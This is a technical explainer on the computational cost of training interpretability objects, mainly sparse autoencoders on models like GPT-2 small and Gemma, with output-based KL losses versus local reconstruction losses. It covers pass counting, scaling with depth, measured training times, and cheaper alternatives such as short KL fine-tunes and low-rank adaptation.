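# The computational cost of interpretability losses that need partial or intervened forward passes

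## What the losses are and how their cost is counted

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs, including which internal quantities matter and what computation connects them. Researchers often train a second, smaller object to explain the network, such as a dictionary of features or a set of switches for the network's parts. Training requires a loss, a number that measures how badly the object is doing, and the choice of loss determines most of the computation required. A loss that depends only on the layer under study takes little computation. A loss that depends on the network's final prediction, with the object in place, requires running the rest of the network on every training step. If this is done for every layer, the work per step grows roughly with the square of the network's depth, whereas the work for an ordinary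 run grows only in proportion to depth.

### Passes, activations and frozen weights

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every position, gives a probability for each possible next token. It first converts each token to a vector, a list of numbers, then passes it through a stack of blocks with identical structure. Each block contains an attention sublayer, which moves information between positions, and an MLP sublayer, a small network that works on each position separately. Both sublayers add their results to the vector instead of overwriting it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model still used as a standard test subject, has 12 blocks and a residual stream 768 numbers wide.

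Weights are numbers that are set during training and stay the same for every input, while activations are numbers the network computes from each input. A forward pass is one run from tokens to predictions. It is a clean pass if nothing inside the network has been changed, and an intervened pass if the researcher has replaced some activations or weights. A partial pass starts from saved activations at a middle layer, or stops at a middle layer. A backward pass runs from the loss back through the blocks and computes gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if each activation or weight changed slightly. An optimizer then shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. In most of this work, the weights of the target model, the network the researcher wants to explain, are frozen, meaning the optimizer does not update them, but gradients still pass through the model to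 reach the object being trained.

To compare the predictions of a clean pass with those of an intervened one, researchers mostly use the KL divergence. For clean probabilities p and intervened probabilities q it is

KL(p, q) = Σ p · log(p / q),

with the sum running over all possible next tokens. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and the clean pass gives them 0.9 and 0.1. An intervened pass that gives 0.85 and 0.15 has a KL divergence of about 0.01, and one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has about 0.37. The order of the arguments matters, and papers differ on which distribution they put first.

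### Local loss and output loss

The contrast is easiest to see with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector a as a sum of a few learned features and so returns an approximation â. The usual way to train one is with a local loss:

local loss = ‖a − â‖² + sparsity penalty.

The first term is the squared error of the approximation, and the penalty keeps the number of active features low. No later block has to run. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, dropped the squared error, put â into the network in place of a, ran the remaining frozen blocks to get new predictions ŷ, and compared those with the clean predictions y:

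output loss = KL(ŷ, y) + sparsity penalty.

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes the same procedure as a recursion. The approximation at layer l goes into block l + 1, that block's output goes into the next, and so on up to layer L, so every block above the intervention runs again.

The extra computation is useful because squared error treats all directions in activation space alike, and the later blocks do not. For example, if an activation is (100, 1) and the later blocks use only the second coordinate, approximating it as (90, 1) gives a squared error of 100 but leaves the output unchanged. The approximation (100, 0) has a squared error of only 1, even though it removes the only information the later blocks use.

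Braun and colleagues found a real case where a large error is harmless. They took the direction along which activations vary most at layer 10 of GPT-2 small, and replaced the component along it with the one from a different text at all positions after the first. This changed the output by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any other of the 30 leading directions. An SAE trained with a local loss nevertheless reproduced the direction faithfully. It used part of its dictionary to do so, with a cluster of 593 features geometrically related to the direction, compared with 2 in an SAE trained on the output and later activations.

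For ordinary features, the size of the activation is a decent guide to how much ablating the feature changes the output. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports 303 ablations, each of which switched off one SAE feature in Pythia-410M, a small open model. Activation size predicted the ranking of the resulting KL divergences with a correlation of 0.896, while a measure that weights each direction by how strongly the output responds to it reached 0.997. The argument for output losses therefore rests on the exceptions, where size misleads. The ratio of squared error to KL divergence also varies with the model, the layer and the scaling of the activations. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, observed ratios from 50 to 1,000.

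With an output loss, the network with the SAE inserted may arrive at the right prediction by a route that the original network never takes, a risk that Braun and colleagues raised themselves. The training signal may also be poor because it has to pass back through many layers. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) splits weight matrices into small components using a local loss, measured at the matrix's own output, in models as large as Qwen-3-8B. To test whether the texts that activate a component belong together, a language model tried to pick out the odd text. On Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 62% of the time for the paper's components and 20% of the time, which is chance, for those of a rival method that relies on output losses. The two methods differ in more than the loss, so the loss may not explain the whole gap, but adding the local loss to the rival method improved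 its components too. Whether output losses are better for large models is an open question, which makes the compute they need matter more.

### The price of one pass

This section measures compute in block evaluations, assuming the target model has L blocks that each take the same amount of compute. A clean forward pass takes L block evaluations, or one full-pass equivalent. The count excludes the compute used to convert tokens to vectors, to convert vectors to probabilities, and to run the object being trained.

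A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass when the weights are being trained, and about the same amount when they are frozen. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts the multiplications for a single N×N weight matrix W. The forward pass computes y = Wx, which takes N² multiplications. The backward pass multiplies the gradient at y by the transpose of W to get the gradient at x, which is used to compute gradients in earlier layers. This takes another N² multiplications. If W is being trained, the backward pass also computes the gradient for W, the outer product of the gradient at y and x, with N² more multiplications.

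Epoch AI found the same two-to-one backward-to-forward ratio for deep networks with large batches, in rough agreement with a profiler. The ratio for the lowest layer is one to one because no layer below it needs a gradient. *SlimFit* (2023) gives an example of a three-layer network whose middle layer is frozen. The gradient still passes through the middle layer's weights to reach the first layer, but the middle layer needs no weight gradient, and its input need not stay in memory. Attention also multiplies activations by other activations, and each of these products requires two more in the backward pass, even when the weights are frozen. Thinking Machines left these operations out of its count, but for long texts they make a backward pass through frozen weights take somewhat more compute than a forward pass.

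A backward pass can also stop early. *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System* (2026) proves that if the lowest k layers are frozen and nothing below them is being trained, the computation takes 2(L − k) steps instead of 2L.

These rules give the compute needed for an output loss at one layer. With an SAE halfway up a deep model, a training step needs one clean forward pass, half a pass from the SAE to the output, and the equivalent of another half to backpropagate to the SAE, for an estimated total of 2 full forward passes. A local loss at the same layer needs only the lower half of the clean pass, or 0.5. Karvonen counted an output loss as two full forward passes plus a backward pass at the usual double rate, for a total of 4. That figure fits an implementation that starts every pass from the tokens and computes weight gradients it will not use, while careful code could reach 2.

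### One intervention at every layer

Now suppose a researcher wants an output loss at every layer, with one intervention per intervened pass. A single clean pass supplies the target predictions, and along the way the program saves the residual stream at the entrance to each block. The intervention at the first block then requires all L blocks to run. The intervention at the second starts from the saved activations and requires L − 1 blocks, and the last requires a single block. The total is

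L + (L − 1) + … + 2 + 1 = L(L + 1)/2 block evaluations.

Dividing by L, the compute for one full pass, gives (L + 1)/2 full-pass equivalents. Without saved activations, each intervened pass starts from the tokens, so the total is L full passes. The estimates below cover only the intervened forward passes, for a shallow research model, a model of ordinary depth and a very deep one.

| Blocks (L) | Block evaluations from saved activations | Full-pass equivalents from saved activations | Full-pass equivalents without them |
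|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 32 | 528 | 16.5 | 32 |
| 96 | 4,656 | 48.5 | 96 |

Saving activations reduces the number of block evaluations by at most a factor of two, so doubling the depth still roughly quadruples them. Each intervened pass also needs a backward pass through the same frozen blocks, which doubles its computation. At 32 blocks, a step therefore takes the equivalent of about 34 full passes, including the clean pass.

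Sums of this shape occur in practice. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained with one KL term for each layer at which a forward pass could switch from one model to another, in place of one for each of the 2^L possible combinations of layers. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, considered a loss that intervenes on one weight matrix at a time. This loss requires a forward pass for each matrix, "which is expensive". Each block holds several matrices, so the number of passes rises faster than in the table.

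Each intervened pass must be computed separately through the upper blocks, even though all the passes share those blocks, because each brings different activations and the blocks are not linear. A ReLU, one of the simplest nonlinear functions, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If 1 and −1 go through it separately, the outputs add up to 1, but if they are added first, the output is 0. Running the blocks once on the sum or average of the inputs therefore can't replace the separate passes. A program can stack the intervened passes into one large batch, which finishes sooner on a graphics processor with spare capacity, but the number of multiplications stays the same.

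Unlike the forward pass, the backward pass is linear once the activations are fixed. The slope of every nonlinear function is then a fixed number, so the backward pass only multiplies gradients by fixed matrices. Two gradients that arrive at the same activation can therefore be summed and propagated down once, with exactly the same result as propagating them separately. This works only below the interventions, where all the passes share the clean activations. Above its own intervention, each pass has its own activations and slopes, so it needs its own backward pass. Sharing saves computation only when something below the interventions is being trained, because if everything there is frozen, no gradient needs to be sent down. When something lower down is being trained, the gradients from the different layers are added one after another on the way down, and a single sweep of at most L blocks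 replaces L separate ones.

### One random layer per step

The simplest remedy is to stop visiting every layer on every step. Write the full loss as a sum ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_L, one term per layer. On each step, draw one layer i at random with equal probability, compute only ℓᵢ, and multiply it by L. The average over all possible draws is

(1/L) · (Lℓ₁ + Lℓ₂ + … + Lℓ_L) = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_L,

so the estimate is unbiased, and the same holds for its gradient. Where the loss is an average over layers, as in the formula in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the factor L drops out. The draw can also favour some layers over others, as long as the multiplier for the sum is one divided by the probability of the layer drawn.

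The intervened pass then runs (L + 1)/2 blocks on average, which is slightly more than half of a full pass (0.63 of a pass at 4 blocks, 0.52 at 32 and 0.51 at 96). With the clean pass and the backward pass through the frozen blocks included, a step at 32 blocks takes about 2 full-pass equivalents, compared with 34 for the full sum.

Estimating the total loss from one randomly drawn layer adds noise. If four layers have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the true total is 8, but the estimate is 4 on three draws out of four and 20 on the other, with a standard deviation of about 7. Noisy gradients require smaller steps or more of them, and how many more depends on how much the layers differ.

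Sampling one layer per step takes more compute overall when each layer has its own separate object, such as one SAE per layer. Each random draw then updates only one SAE, so a given SAE is updated once every L steps on average. With L = 32, a sampled step takes much less compute than a step of the full sum, but updating each SAE once on average takes 32 sampled steps. Their intervened passes together take as much compute as those in one step of the full sum, but they also need 32 clean passes instead of one. The total is about 65 full-pass equivalents, nearly twice the 34 of the full sum. Sampling saves compute when the same trained weights affect the loss at many layers, because an update based on one layer can then also reduce the loss at others.

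### Memory, caching and time on the clock

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) lists what training keeps in memory: the weights, their gradients, the optimizer's running statistics and the activations stored for the backward pass. Freezing the target model removes its weight gradients and optimizer statistics. Its activations must still be stored if an output loss is backpropagated through it, but not if it only runs forward, like the reference model in reinforcement learning. Stored activations grow with depth, width and batch size, as *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (2025) notes. Stacking all the intervened passes of a 32-block model into one batch means holding roughly 16.5 passes' worth of activations at once. Running the passes one after another and adding up the gradients avoids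 this, but loses the speed of running them in parallel.

An output loss also rules out ways of reducing computation that a local loss allows. With a local loss, a researcher can run the target model once, stop at the layer of interest, store the activations on disk, shuffle them, and train any number of SAEs from the same store. Shuffling improves training, but it isn't possible with an output loss because later attention sublayers need whole texts in their original order. The model also can't stop early, and stored activations can't replace the later blocks, which have to run on the SAE's output as it changes. Karvonen put the combined effect at up to 48 times as much computation in the target model for six SAEs at a middle layer, multiplying a factor of 4 for the extra passes, 2 for running past the middle layer, and 6 for not sharing activations among the SAEs. Training the SAEs themselves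 adds further computation in both cases, so the ratio in hours is smaller.

Passes with equal operation counts can also take different amounts of time. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026), the backward pass through frozen, compressed weights involved the same arithmetic as the forward pass but read the weights in a different order. It ran on a generic routine that used the graphics processor's ordinary arithmetic units, which made it 1.65 to 2.13 times slower than with an accelerated routine.

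Braun and colleagues measured SAE training times on GPT-2 small. With a local loss, training time rose from 3 hours 45 minutes at layer 2 to 5 hours 19 minutes at layer 10, because more blocks have to run before the activations are ready. With an output loss, it fell from 12 hours 24 minutes at layer 2 to 10 hours 12 minutes at layer 10. The block count, assuming saved activations, implies that this time should have halved, but it fell by only 18%. Part of the reason must be the SAE, whose cost is the same at every depth. It had about 71 million weights, all being trained, compared with some 85 million in the target model's 12 blocks.

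## Sparse autoencoders trained on the model's output

Researchers usually train SAEs on stored, shuffled activations, so the target model doesn't have to run during training. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) used this method to train and release more than 400 SAEs on Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 models, covering every layer and sublayer of the versions with 2 and 9 billion weights. They shuffled the activations in buckets of about a million, so that each batch mixed tokens from many texts. The activations for 8 billion tokens at one site in the 9-billion model filled about 100 TiB of disk, and the whole project stored about 20 PiB. Even so, they calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as running the model to regenerate them once.

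Where disks are too small or too slow, the model can write activations to a buffer in memory instead. *Llama Scope* (2024) did this with Llama-3.1-8B, because a token takes 2 bytes as text and about 8,000 as an activation vector. The SAEs drew vectors from the buffer in random order, and whenever they had used half of it, the model refilled it and the program shuffled it again. Either way, the model runs only forward passes.

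Output losses for SAEs began with end-to-end training, which Braun and colleagues introduced in May 2024. It runs the model as part of SAE training, and later work tried to reduce the compute this takes. A 2023 method called codebook features had also trained sparse features through a whole network, but to perform well it had to train the network's own weights too. Braun and colleagues kept those weights frozen, so the features had to fit the original model.

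### Three losses

The SAE has two parts. An encoder turns the activation vector a into a much longer vector f of feature activations, most of them zero, and a dictionary D turns f back into an approximation â:

f = ReLU(Wa + b), â = Dᵀf + c,

where W, D, b and c are all trained. On GPT-2 small, f has 46,080 numbers, 60 times as many as a. Each row of D is one feature's direction, scaled to length one.

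Braun and colleagues compared the local loss with the KL loss, which they call end-to-end, and with a third loss that adds the squared errors at later layers. For an SAE at layer l of a model with L layers, the third loss is

end-to-end plus downstream = KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖f‖₁ + β/(L − l) · Σₖ ‖âₖ − aₖ‖²

All three losses share the sparsity penalty φ‖f‖₁, where ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the feature activations and φ sets the penalty's strength. In the downstream sum, k runs over the layers after l, aₖ is the activation in the clean pass, and âₖ is the activation at the same place in the intervened pass. The weight β is split evenly among these layers. Because the sum excludes layer l, it doesn't directly penalize the SAE for dropping parts of the activation that later layers don't use.

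### One training step of each

Braun and colleagues number layers from zero, so an SAE at layer 6 of GPT-2 small reads the residual stream between the first six transformer blocks and the last six.

With the local loss, the target model runs only its lower six blocks, which is half a full-pass equivalent. An end-to-end step takes a clean pass through all 12 blocks, then an intervened pass and a backward pass through the upper six. That makes 12 + 6 + 6 = 24 block evaluations, or an estimated 2 full-pass equivalents.

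Adding the downstream terms leaves the count at 24. The clean pass has already produced every aₖ and the intervened pass every âₖ, so the program only has to store them and subtract. The new terms also need no separate backward pass, because their gradients are added to the KL term's gradient as it propagates back through the layers. Training the layer 6 SAE on one A100 graphics processor took 11 hours 20 minutes without the downstream terms and 11 hours 24 minutes with them.

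### Fewer active features for the same performance

Braun and colleagues trained each type at layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small, on 400,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. They judged each SAE by inserting it into the model and measuring how much the cross-entropy (the next-token loss) rose above 3.139, its value without an SAE. They then picked three SAEs at layer 6 that raised the loss by similar amounts.

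| Loss | Active features per token | Features that ever activate | Increase in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end plus downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

An increase of 0.145 means the typical probability of the correct next token falls by about 13%. The local SAE needed around twice as many active features as the others, or more, to keep the increase that low. The pattern was similar at layers 2 and 10. With equal numbers of active features, both end-to-end types caused less than 45% of the local SAE's increase.

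The end-to-end SAEs used more computation than the local SAE, so Braun and colleagues tested whether the local SAE could match them if it used more too. At layer 6, they enlarged its dictionary from 60 to 100 times the width of the residual stream and, separately, doubled the number of training texts. Neither change noticeably improved the local SAE, so the extra computation in end-to-end training produced a benefit that more local training did not.

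The evidence comes from small models, though. The other model tested was Tinystories-1M, which has a million weights and was trained on simple children's stories. An SAE halfway through its eight layers showed the same advantage. Braun and colleagues made many of their design choices on this model to save time and money. They also didn't test the main comparison for significance across random seeds, citing the computation required.

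In the interpretability test, GPT-4 Turbo wrote an explanation of each feature from five texts that activated it strongly, and GPT-3.5 Turbo used the explanation to predict the feature's activations on other texts. The test compared local and downstream SAEs, with about 200 features scored per SAE. When the two types had similar numbers of active features, their scores did not differ detectably. When they damaged the model's predictions by similar amounts, the downstream features scored slightly higher at layers 2 and 6 and about the same at layer 10. Neither type was clearly better in a further test of whether the model still matched verbs to their subjects with an SAE inserted.

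### Why training took 2.5 times as long

In slides from October 2024, Braun and colleagues put the training time of SAEs trained on the model's output at 2.5 times that of local SAEs, for training from scratch on GPT-2 small. Counting only blocks would give a ratio of 16 at layer 2, 4 at layer 6 and 1.6 at layer 10, but that count omits two kinds of work that take up most of a training step on a model this small.

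The larger part of the computation is the SAE itself. For every token, each of its 71 million weights takes one multiplication in the forward pass and one more for its gradient. The gradient must also pass back through the dictionary, which holds half of the weights, to reach the encoder, bringing the total to 177 million multiplications. A forward pass through one block of GPT-2 small takes about 7 million, so training the SAE takes as much computation as 25 blocks, or about two full forward passes through the model.

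The rest of the work is converting vectors to probabilities. With about 50,000 possible tokens, each conversion takes 39 million multiplications. An end-to-end step does this work in the clean pass, the intervened pass and the backward pass, while a local step stops long before reaching it. Adding both kinds of work to the block counts brings the estimates close to the measured times.

| Layer | Ratio from blocks alone (estimate) | Ratio with SAE and conversion (estimate) | Local (measured) | End-to-end (measured) | Measured ratio |
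|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 2.7 | 3 h 45 min | 12 h 24 min | 3.3 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.1 | 4 h 45 min | 11 h 20 min | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 5 h 19 min | 10 h 12 min | 1.9 |

The three measured ratios average about 2.5. The remaining gap may come from how the intervened pass runs. *e2e_sae*, the library Braun maintains for this kind of training, has separate methods for passes with and without SAEs. If the method with SAEs starts again from the tokens instead of from the saved activation, the estimates rise to 2.8, 2.3 and 1.9.

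The figure of 2.5 is tied to a shallow model with a very wide SAE. A dictionary 60 times as wide as the residual stream takes about as much computation as 25 blocks, whatever the model's width, because the computation for both the SAE and the blocks grows with the square of the width. The target model's share of the computation grows with depth. For an SAE in the middle of a 96-block model, a local step would take about 48 + 25 = 73 block evaluations and an end-to-end step about 192 + 25 = 217, or 3 times as many. Braun and colleagues suggest using smaller dictionaries to shorten training, and on Tinystories-1M a dictionary only 5 times as wide as the residual stream still worked well. However, this shortens local training by the same amount, so the ratio moves closer to 4.

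### The same output by a different route

Training with the KL loss alone kept the model's predictions close to the original, but not its later activations. Among the layer 6 SAEs in the first table, the KL-only SAE had much larger squared errors than the local SAE at every later layer, and the same was true of SAEs at layers 2 and 10. This undermines the features as an explanation of the model, because they are supposed to describe what it does without intervention. For example, a feature might work by relying on a transformation in a later block that the original model never uses, or uses for another purpose.

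Part of the drift is a change in vector length. At layer 6, the vectors from the KL-only SAE had on average 31% of the original length, compared with 92% for the local SAE (both figures exclude the first token, whose activations are unusually large). The model can still work with the shorter vectors because each sublayer rescales its input to a standard length. But the sublayer then adds its output to the shrunken vector. Suppose the original residual stream has length 100 and a sublayer adds a vector of length 10. If the stream shrinks to 31, the sublayer still adds about 10, so its contribution is about three times as large relative to the stream. When Braun and colleagues rescaled all activations to equal length before comparing them, the match improved greatly, but the KL-only SAE still drifted further than the others.

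The downstream terms penalise the drift in the layers after the SAE. With these terms, the errors at later layers were almost the same as for the local SAE, and the SAE kept most of its advantage in active features. It still reproduced the layer 6 activation less well than the local SAE, as expected, because the loss has no term for that layer.

These terms add almost no computation, but they have drawbacks. Squared error at a later layer, like squared error at the SAE's own layer, counts directions that affect nothing further up. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the terms may therefore pull the SAE towards less important features. The weight β also needs tuning, and each value tried requires another end-to-end training run. Braun and colleagues used 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 but 0.05 at layer 10.

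### Different features from different seeds

Braun and colleagues also repeated their training with a second random seed, which changed both the SAE's initial weights and the sample of texts. Each type of SAE performed about as well as before. The local and downstream SAEs also learned similar features in both runs, but the KL-only SAE's features pointed in quite different directions. Many different dictionaries can apparently produce the same predictions, and the KL loss does not favor one over another. A single KL-only SAE is therefore weak evidence of which features the model itself uses.

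Later work showed that local SAEs are less consistent than this contrast suggests. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP sublayer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of features were shared across seeds. SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty on ‖f‖₁, the design that Braun and colleagues used, were more consistent across seeds than newer TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest feature activations and set the rest to zero.

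For local SAEs, the features that change from run to run seem to matter little. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs at layer 7 of GPT-2, identical except for the seed. On average, a feature from one run had a close match in about 75% of the others. Many features recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. Removing these unstable features barely changed the model's next-token loss, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones. This finding may not extend to KL-only SAEs. Their dictionaries differed as a whole between runs, so the features that the predictions depend on must have differed too.

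### One autoencoder per layer

All of these experiments insert one SAE into the model at a time. Covering every layer of GPT-2 small takes 12 SAEs, one at the input to each block. If they share a clean pass and each has its own intervened pass, the L(L + 1)/2 sum gives 78 block evaluations forward and 78 backward. Including the clean pass, the target model runs an estimated 14 full-pass equivalents per step, compared with 25 for twelve separate training runs that each have their own clean pass. A local loss needs at most one, because a single clean pass supplies the activations for every layer. Multiplying the average measured run time by 12 gives about 136 hours on one A100 for end-to-end SAEs and 55 hours for local SAEs trained one by one.

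At this depth, training the SAEs still takes more computation than running the target model. Each of the twelve SAEs takes as much computation per step as 25 block evaluations, for a total of 300, compared with 168 for the clean, intervened and backward passes. But the SAEs' computation grows in proportion to depth, while that of the intervened passes grows with the square of depth. The two are equal at about 24 blocks, and in deeper models the intervened passes take more.

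Inserting all the SAEs into the same intervened pass would avoid compute that grows with the square of the model's depth. Each training step would then need one clean pass, one intervened pass and one backward pass. This is about 3 full-pass equivalents at any depth, compared with 34 for separate interventions in a 32-block model. Braun and colleagues list "training multiple SAEs at different layers concurrently" as a possible way to reduce training time.

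The saving means that only the lowest SAE is still trained on clean activations, while every other one is trained on vectors that the SAEs below it have already altered. If each SAE lost 5% of the useful signal and the losses compounded, 54% would be left after 12 of them. The alternative-pathway problem also gets worse, since a lower SAE can pass on information in a form that only a higher SAE can restore. Downstream terms would limit this with little extra compute, because the clean activations are available at every layer for comparison.

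*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2025 paper that trains one SAE on the input of an MLP sublayer and another on its output, gives some evidence of the difficulty. Its original design sent the first SAE's approximation through the MLP to the second SAE. The second SAE's training data therefore changed whenever the first SAE changed, and early in training the second SAE had nothing meaningful to learn from. Sending the clean activations through the MLP instead solved the problem. With an output loss at every layer, however, this solution again requires a separate intervened pass for each SAE if every SAE is to receive clean activations and still affect the predictions.

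Starting end-to-end training from SAEs that already work would avoid the chaotic early phase. Braun and colleagues suggested local SAEs as a starting point because they found the local and downstream features similar enough. Karvonen later showed that a short fine-tune with a KL term can recover most of the benefit of end-to-end training.

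## Cheaper substitutes for output training of autoencoders

Steps with an output loss take more compute, so Karvonen first trains the SAE on local error as usual, then inserts it into the model and adds a KL term to the loss for only the last 25 million tokens. SAEs typically train on 250 million to 5 billion tokens, so this last stage covers between 0.5% and 10% of training.

### A short fine-tune with a KL term

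The loss in the last stage is

fine-tuning loss = ½ · (‖a − â‖² + α · KL), where α = ‖a − â‖² / KL.

The program recalculates α for every batch and treats it as a constant when computing gradients. If gradients also passed through α, α · KL would be equivalent to the squared error, and the KL term would have no effect. Suppose a batch has a squared error of 2 and a KL divergence of 0.01. Then α is 200, both terms equal 2, and the loss is 2, the same as the squared error alone. The sparsity penalty therefore stays as strong relative to the rest of the loss as it was in the local stage. Braun and colleagues had to tune the balance between their terms by hand.

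Karvonen also fine-tuned with the KL term alone. Next-token loss was almost the same as with both terms, but squared error was much higher. The local term therefore keeps the SAE's output closer to the original activations.

In the main experiments, Karvonen trained an SAE on Pythia-160M with 16,000 features, 80 of them active per token. The SAEs for Gemma-2-2B had 65,000 features, with 20, 40, 80 or 160 active per token. Every SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The end-to-end SAEs used the mixed loss throughout, and the others used it only to fine-tune during the final 5% of training. Across the experiments, fine-tuning cut the cross-entropy gap, the rise in next-token loss from inserting the SAE into the model, by 20% to 50%.

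The fine-tuned SAEs matched or beat the end-to-end ones at K = 40, 80 and 160, in about half the training time. At K = 20 they did worse and had not converged, and Karvonen suggests that they needed more data or a different learning rate. At K = 160, local training alone did as well as end-to-end training or slightly better. Output training therefore seems to help most for very sparse SAEs, which is also where fine-tuning did worse than end-to-end training.

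Results were mixed on SAEBench, a suite that tests how useful an SAE's features are for practical tasks. Karvonen fine-tuned existing SAEs from the suite for 15 million tokens. The ReLU SAEs improved on sparse probing, which tests whether single features track known concepts. They also improved on RAVEL, which tests whether editing features can change one fact the model recalls about a city, such as its location, without changing others. But they got worse at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier. TopK SAEs changed less, improving at removing spurious correlations and getting worse on RAVEL.

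SAEs trained end to end from the start scored clearly lower on several of these tests than locally trained ones, despite similar next-token losses. Karvonen suspected the lack of shuffling, which leaves each batch with neighbouring tokens from very few texts. But raising the batch from 2 texts to 32 during fine-tuning made little difference, which is some evidence against this explanation. Karvonen also suggests that end-to-end features may be closer to what the model computes, and that the tests may favour features that people find easy to interpret.

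### Recounting the factor of 48

Karvonen's factor of 48 is the ratio of the target model's computation under the output loss to its computation under the local loss, for six SAEs at the middle layer. The local loss takes the equivalent of 0.5 full passes in total, because all six SAEs share half a clean pass. The output loss takes the equivalent of 4 full passes per SAE, or 24 in total, because each SAE has its own forward and backward passes.

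The factor of 4 is the easiest to reduce, because the target model's weights are frozen and the SAE sits halfway through the model. The estimates below change one assumption at a time, cumulatively.

| Change in assumptions | Output loss, six SAEs | Local loss, six SAEs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen's count | 24 | 0.5 | 48 |
| No gradients for frozen weights | 18 | 0.5 | 36 |
| Backward pass stops at the SAE | 15 | 0.5 | 30 |
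| Intervened pass starts from saved activations | 12 | 0.5 | 24 |
| All six SAEs train together and share a clean pass | 7 | 0.5 | 14 |
| Local training runs the model to the end | 7 | 1 | 7 |

The first three changes only require careful code. Training six SAEs together also requires enough memory to hold them all next to the model. The last row gives up a saving that local training could have, and Karvonen's experiments also gave it up. The halved training time in those experiments implies that a step with the mixed loss took about 2.1 times as long as a local step. That ratio is for one SAE at a time and includes the work of training the SAE, which is similar under both losses.

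The case for the short fine-tune hardly depends on which row is right. If 5% of tokens use the output loss, the fine-tune recipe saves an estimated 93% of the target model's computation under Karvonen's count and 88% under the count of 14. The savings are similar because the fine-tune makes up an estimated 72% of the recipe's computation under Karvonen's count and 42% under the count of 14, so if output steps need less computation, both the recipe and full output training do too.

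### Adapting the model around a fixed autoencoder

In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark left the SAE alone and changed the model. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small trainable correction to a frozen weight matrix W:

y = Wx + ABx,

where A and B are thin matrices whose product has a low rank, such as 64. Training adjusts only A and B, to minimize the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the adapted model with the SAE inserted.

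The compute needed for a training step depends on where the corrections are. If they are only above an SAE at the middle layer, the clean pass takes 1 full-pass equivalent and the intervened and backward passes take half each, for an estimated total of 2. If they are in every layer, they also change the activations below the SAE, so the intervened pass must start from the tokens and the total is about 3. For SAEs without a fixed number of active features, Chen and colleagues adapted only the layers above, because corrections below could change how many features are active.

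Adapting the layers above Gemma Scope SAEs on 15 million tokens closed 30% to 55% of the cross-entropy gap. Adaptation worked better on larger models, up to 27 billion weights. To compare it with end-to-end training, the researchers trained their own TopK SAEs on two models and adapted every layer. On Gemma-2-2B, a partly trained local SAE plus adaptation reached a next-token loss of 2.57 in 12 hours, whereas an end-to-end SAE took 243 hours. On Llama-3.2-1B, the speedup shrank from 10 times to 2 times as the target loss got lower, and the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss than adaptation. These ratios may overstate adaptation's advantage, since the researchers did not tune the learning rate for end-to-end training and stopped it after more than a week, before it converged.

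Adaptation needed about 130 times fewer backward passes through Gemma-2-2B because it used 15 million tokens instead of 2 billion. The time saved was much smaller because the local SAE still had to be trained first.

One objection to adapting the model is that the researcher then explains a different model. Chen and colleagues reply that inserting an SAE already changes the model, and that adaptation brings its predictions closer to the original model's. They also checked whether the adapted model computed those predictions differently. Adaptation brought the activations in the layers after the SAE slightly closer to the original ones, so the drift that Braun and colleagues saw with KL-only SAEs did not appear.

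Chen and colleagues also inserted several SAEs into Llama-3.1-8B at once, in a single intervened pass, and the SAEs' errors compounded badly. Adaptation lowered the next-token loss from 7.83 to 2.78 with seven SAEs, and from 3.55 to 2.45 with three, which is below the loss with a single SAE and no adaptation. This makes joint insertion far more usable, but the remaining damage is large, even though seven SAEs cover fewer than a quarter of the model's 32 blocks.

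Karvonen compared fine-tuning the SAE with adapting the model on Gemma-2-2B, using 25 million tokens for each. Fine-tuning the SAE did slightly better than adapting every layer and much better than adapting only the layers above the SAE. It also leaves the model unchanged, which makes it the better default for most interpretability work.

### Repairs that do not add up

Karvonen found that a small linear map or a small MLP placed after the SAE achieved roughly 60% of the gain from fine-tuning, but adding either one to an SAE that had already been fine-tuned gained almost nothing. This suggests that these methods fix mostly the same errors.

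Other results suggest that the error they share is simple. A rank-2 correction to the SAE's weights captured more than half the gain of full fine-tuning. Such a correction acts along only two directions in each weight matrix, far too few to give tens of thousands of features new meanings. Chen and colleagues found that adapting only the first layer above the SAE gave 88% of the improvement from adapting every layer above it. Local training therefore seems to find useful features but combine them with a systematic error that a small correction can remove.

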